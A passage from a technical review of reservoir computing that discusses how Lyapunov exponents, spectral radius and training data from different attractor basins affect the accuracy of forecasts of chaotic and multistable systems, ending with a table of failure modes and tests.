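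With Hart's time step of 0.02, an exponent of −14.6 means that a difference shrinks to 75 per cent of its size at each step. Differences within the reservoir have to shrink faster than that, so the reservoir must be far from the edge of chaos. Otherwise, the forecast has the reservoir's own slower rate of decay in place of the true exponent, and it returns to the attractor too slowly after a disturbance. With an exponent of −5 instead of −14.6, the return would take almost three times as long. Carroll's reservoirs had the same mismatch of speeds.

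The estimates became unreliable above a spectral radius of about 0.8. The limit was 0.7 for a version of the Lorenz system with an exponent of −26.5, and 0.9 for the four-variable Qi system, whose most negative exponent is −35.1. The Qi system contracts fastest but allowed the largest spectral radius because its signal made the reservoir respond faster. Hart therefore considers the reservoir's exponent under real input a more reliable predictor than the spectral radius.

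These results contradict the advice to operate near the edge, but they come from a task that needs no memory. Hart's reservoirs received every variable of the system, which is enough to determine its next state, and Hart found that even networks without recurrent connections could do well. A reservoir that receives only one variable has to infer the others from past values, which may require slower forgetting. The best setting could also differ when the goal is an accurate short-term forecast. Roig and colleagues' networks, for example, predicted the next Lorenz value best when their exponent was just below zero, although they received a much weaker input.

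### Starting points the network has not seen

Many systems have several attractors, and the starting state determines which one they reach. The set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its basin. In *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, Zhang and Cornelius (2022) used a pendulum that swings erratically above three magnets before coming to rest near one of them.

In the first, easy test, each standard reservoir learned a single complete path and then had to reproduce it after receiving the beginning of the path as a warm-up. In one example, the forecasts failed unless the warm-up lasted about 6 units of time, or 300 steps. By then the pendulum had almost lost the energy it needed to escape from its final magnet, so there was little left to predict. Doubling the reservoir's size didn't help.

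Zhang and Cornelius then tried a variant that replaces the reservoir with fixed nonlinear functions of the last few states, and so needs hardly any warm-up. With 1,000 general-purpose functions, it fitted the training data almost perfectly but predicted the correct magnet for only 53 per cent of starting points, where guessing would give 33 per cent. With the exact formula for the magnetic forces, accuracy rose to almost 99 per cent, but an error of about 1 per cent in the magnets' assumed positions reduced accuracy to below 50 per cent. The models often predicted the wrong magnet even for starting points in the training data.

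This failure can't show up in the Lyapunov exponent, because the three magnets form a symmetrical triangle and the pendulum has the same exponent at each of them. With Zhang and Cornelius's friction, the exponent is −0.1 per unit of time whether the forecast ends at the right magnet or the wrong one. The prediction is hard because small errors grow temporarily before the pendulum settles.

Strict contraction would make a model of the pendulum worse. A contracting network that runs without outside input can have only one resting state, so it would end up there from every starting point. *R2DN* recommends contracting models for unseen starting states, which is sensible when the input, rather than the starting state, should determine the answer.

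Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved that if the data come from only some of a system's basins and the model can represent any smooth dynamics, infinitely many models fit those data perfectly but are wrong elsewhere. They trained three common types of model on data from one of the Duffing oscillator's two basins. All three failed in the other basin, and more data from the first did not help. The same models could learn both basins when trained on data from both.

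Further training can destroy a correct solution. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both basins and continued to train them on only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed, so testing only in the training basin would not have revealed the damage.

They also examined whether a higher initial gain would help. At a low gain, every random network had a single resting state. Networks with higher gains had several attractors or cycles and were almost impossible to train, although their dynamics might seem a better starting point for learning a system with two basins.

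Some results are more encouraging. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) presents reservoir computers that generalise to unseen regions, and compares them with a simple baseline that picks the resting state nearest to the end of the warm-up. This comparison shows whether a network predicts anything that isn't already obvious from the warm-up. Jalan and colleagues describe reservoirs that receive a system parameter as an extra input. After training at a few parameter values on one side of an abrupt transition, these reservoirs can reproduce the system's behaviour on the other side.

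### Which failures an exponent can reveal

A Lyapunov exponent is most useful when its expected value is known. If the target is chaotic but the closed-loop network has a negative exponent, the long-run forecast will be wrong, even if the network predicts single steps well. A positive exponent is an equally clear warning when the target should come to rest. Comparing the full Lyapunov spectra of the network and the target can also reveal a reservoir that responds too slowly.

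However, a forecast can have the right exponents and still be wrong. For one measure of error, Göring and colleagues make forecasts from many starting states and count the share that fail. To pass, a forecast must have exponents with the right signs, a largest exponent close to the true value, and an end point in the right part of the state space. Without the third condition, a pendulum model could pass even if it always predicted the wrong magnet, much as the looped networks settled on wrong answers.

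| Failure | What the exponent shows | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic target, but the forecast settles | wrong sign in closed loop | compare long forecasts with the real system |
| Reservoir responds too slowly | too close to zero under real input | disturb the forecast and time its recovery |
| Large temporary growth | possibly nothing | record the largest growth over the length of use |
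| Small input changes chosen by an attacker | possibly nothing | run the attack |
| Wrong but stable attractor | possibly nothing | start from many states, including other basins |

The last test requires data from the other basins or knowledge of the system's equations. Without either, a network with a good exponent and a low test error may still give a completely wrong forecast from a new starting point.
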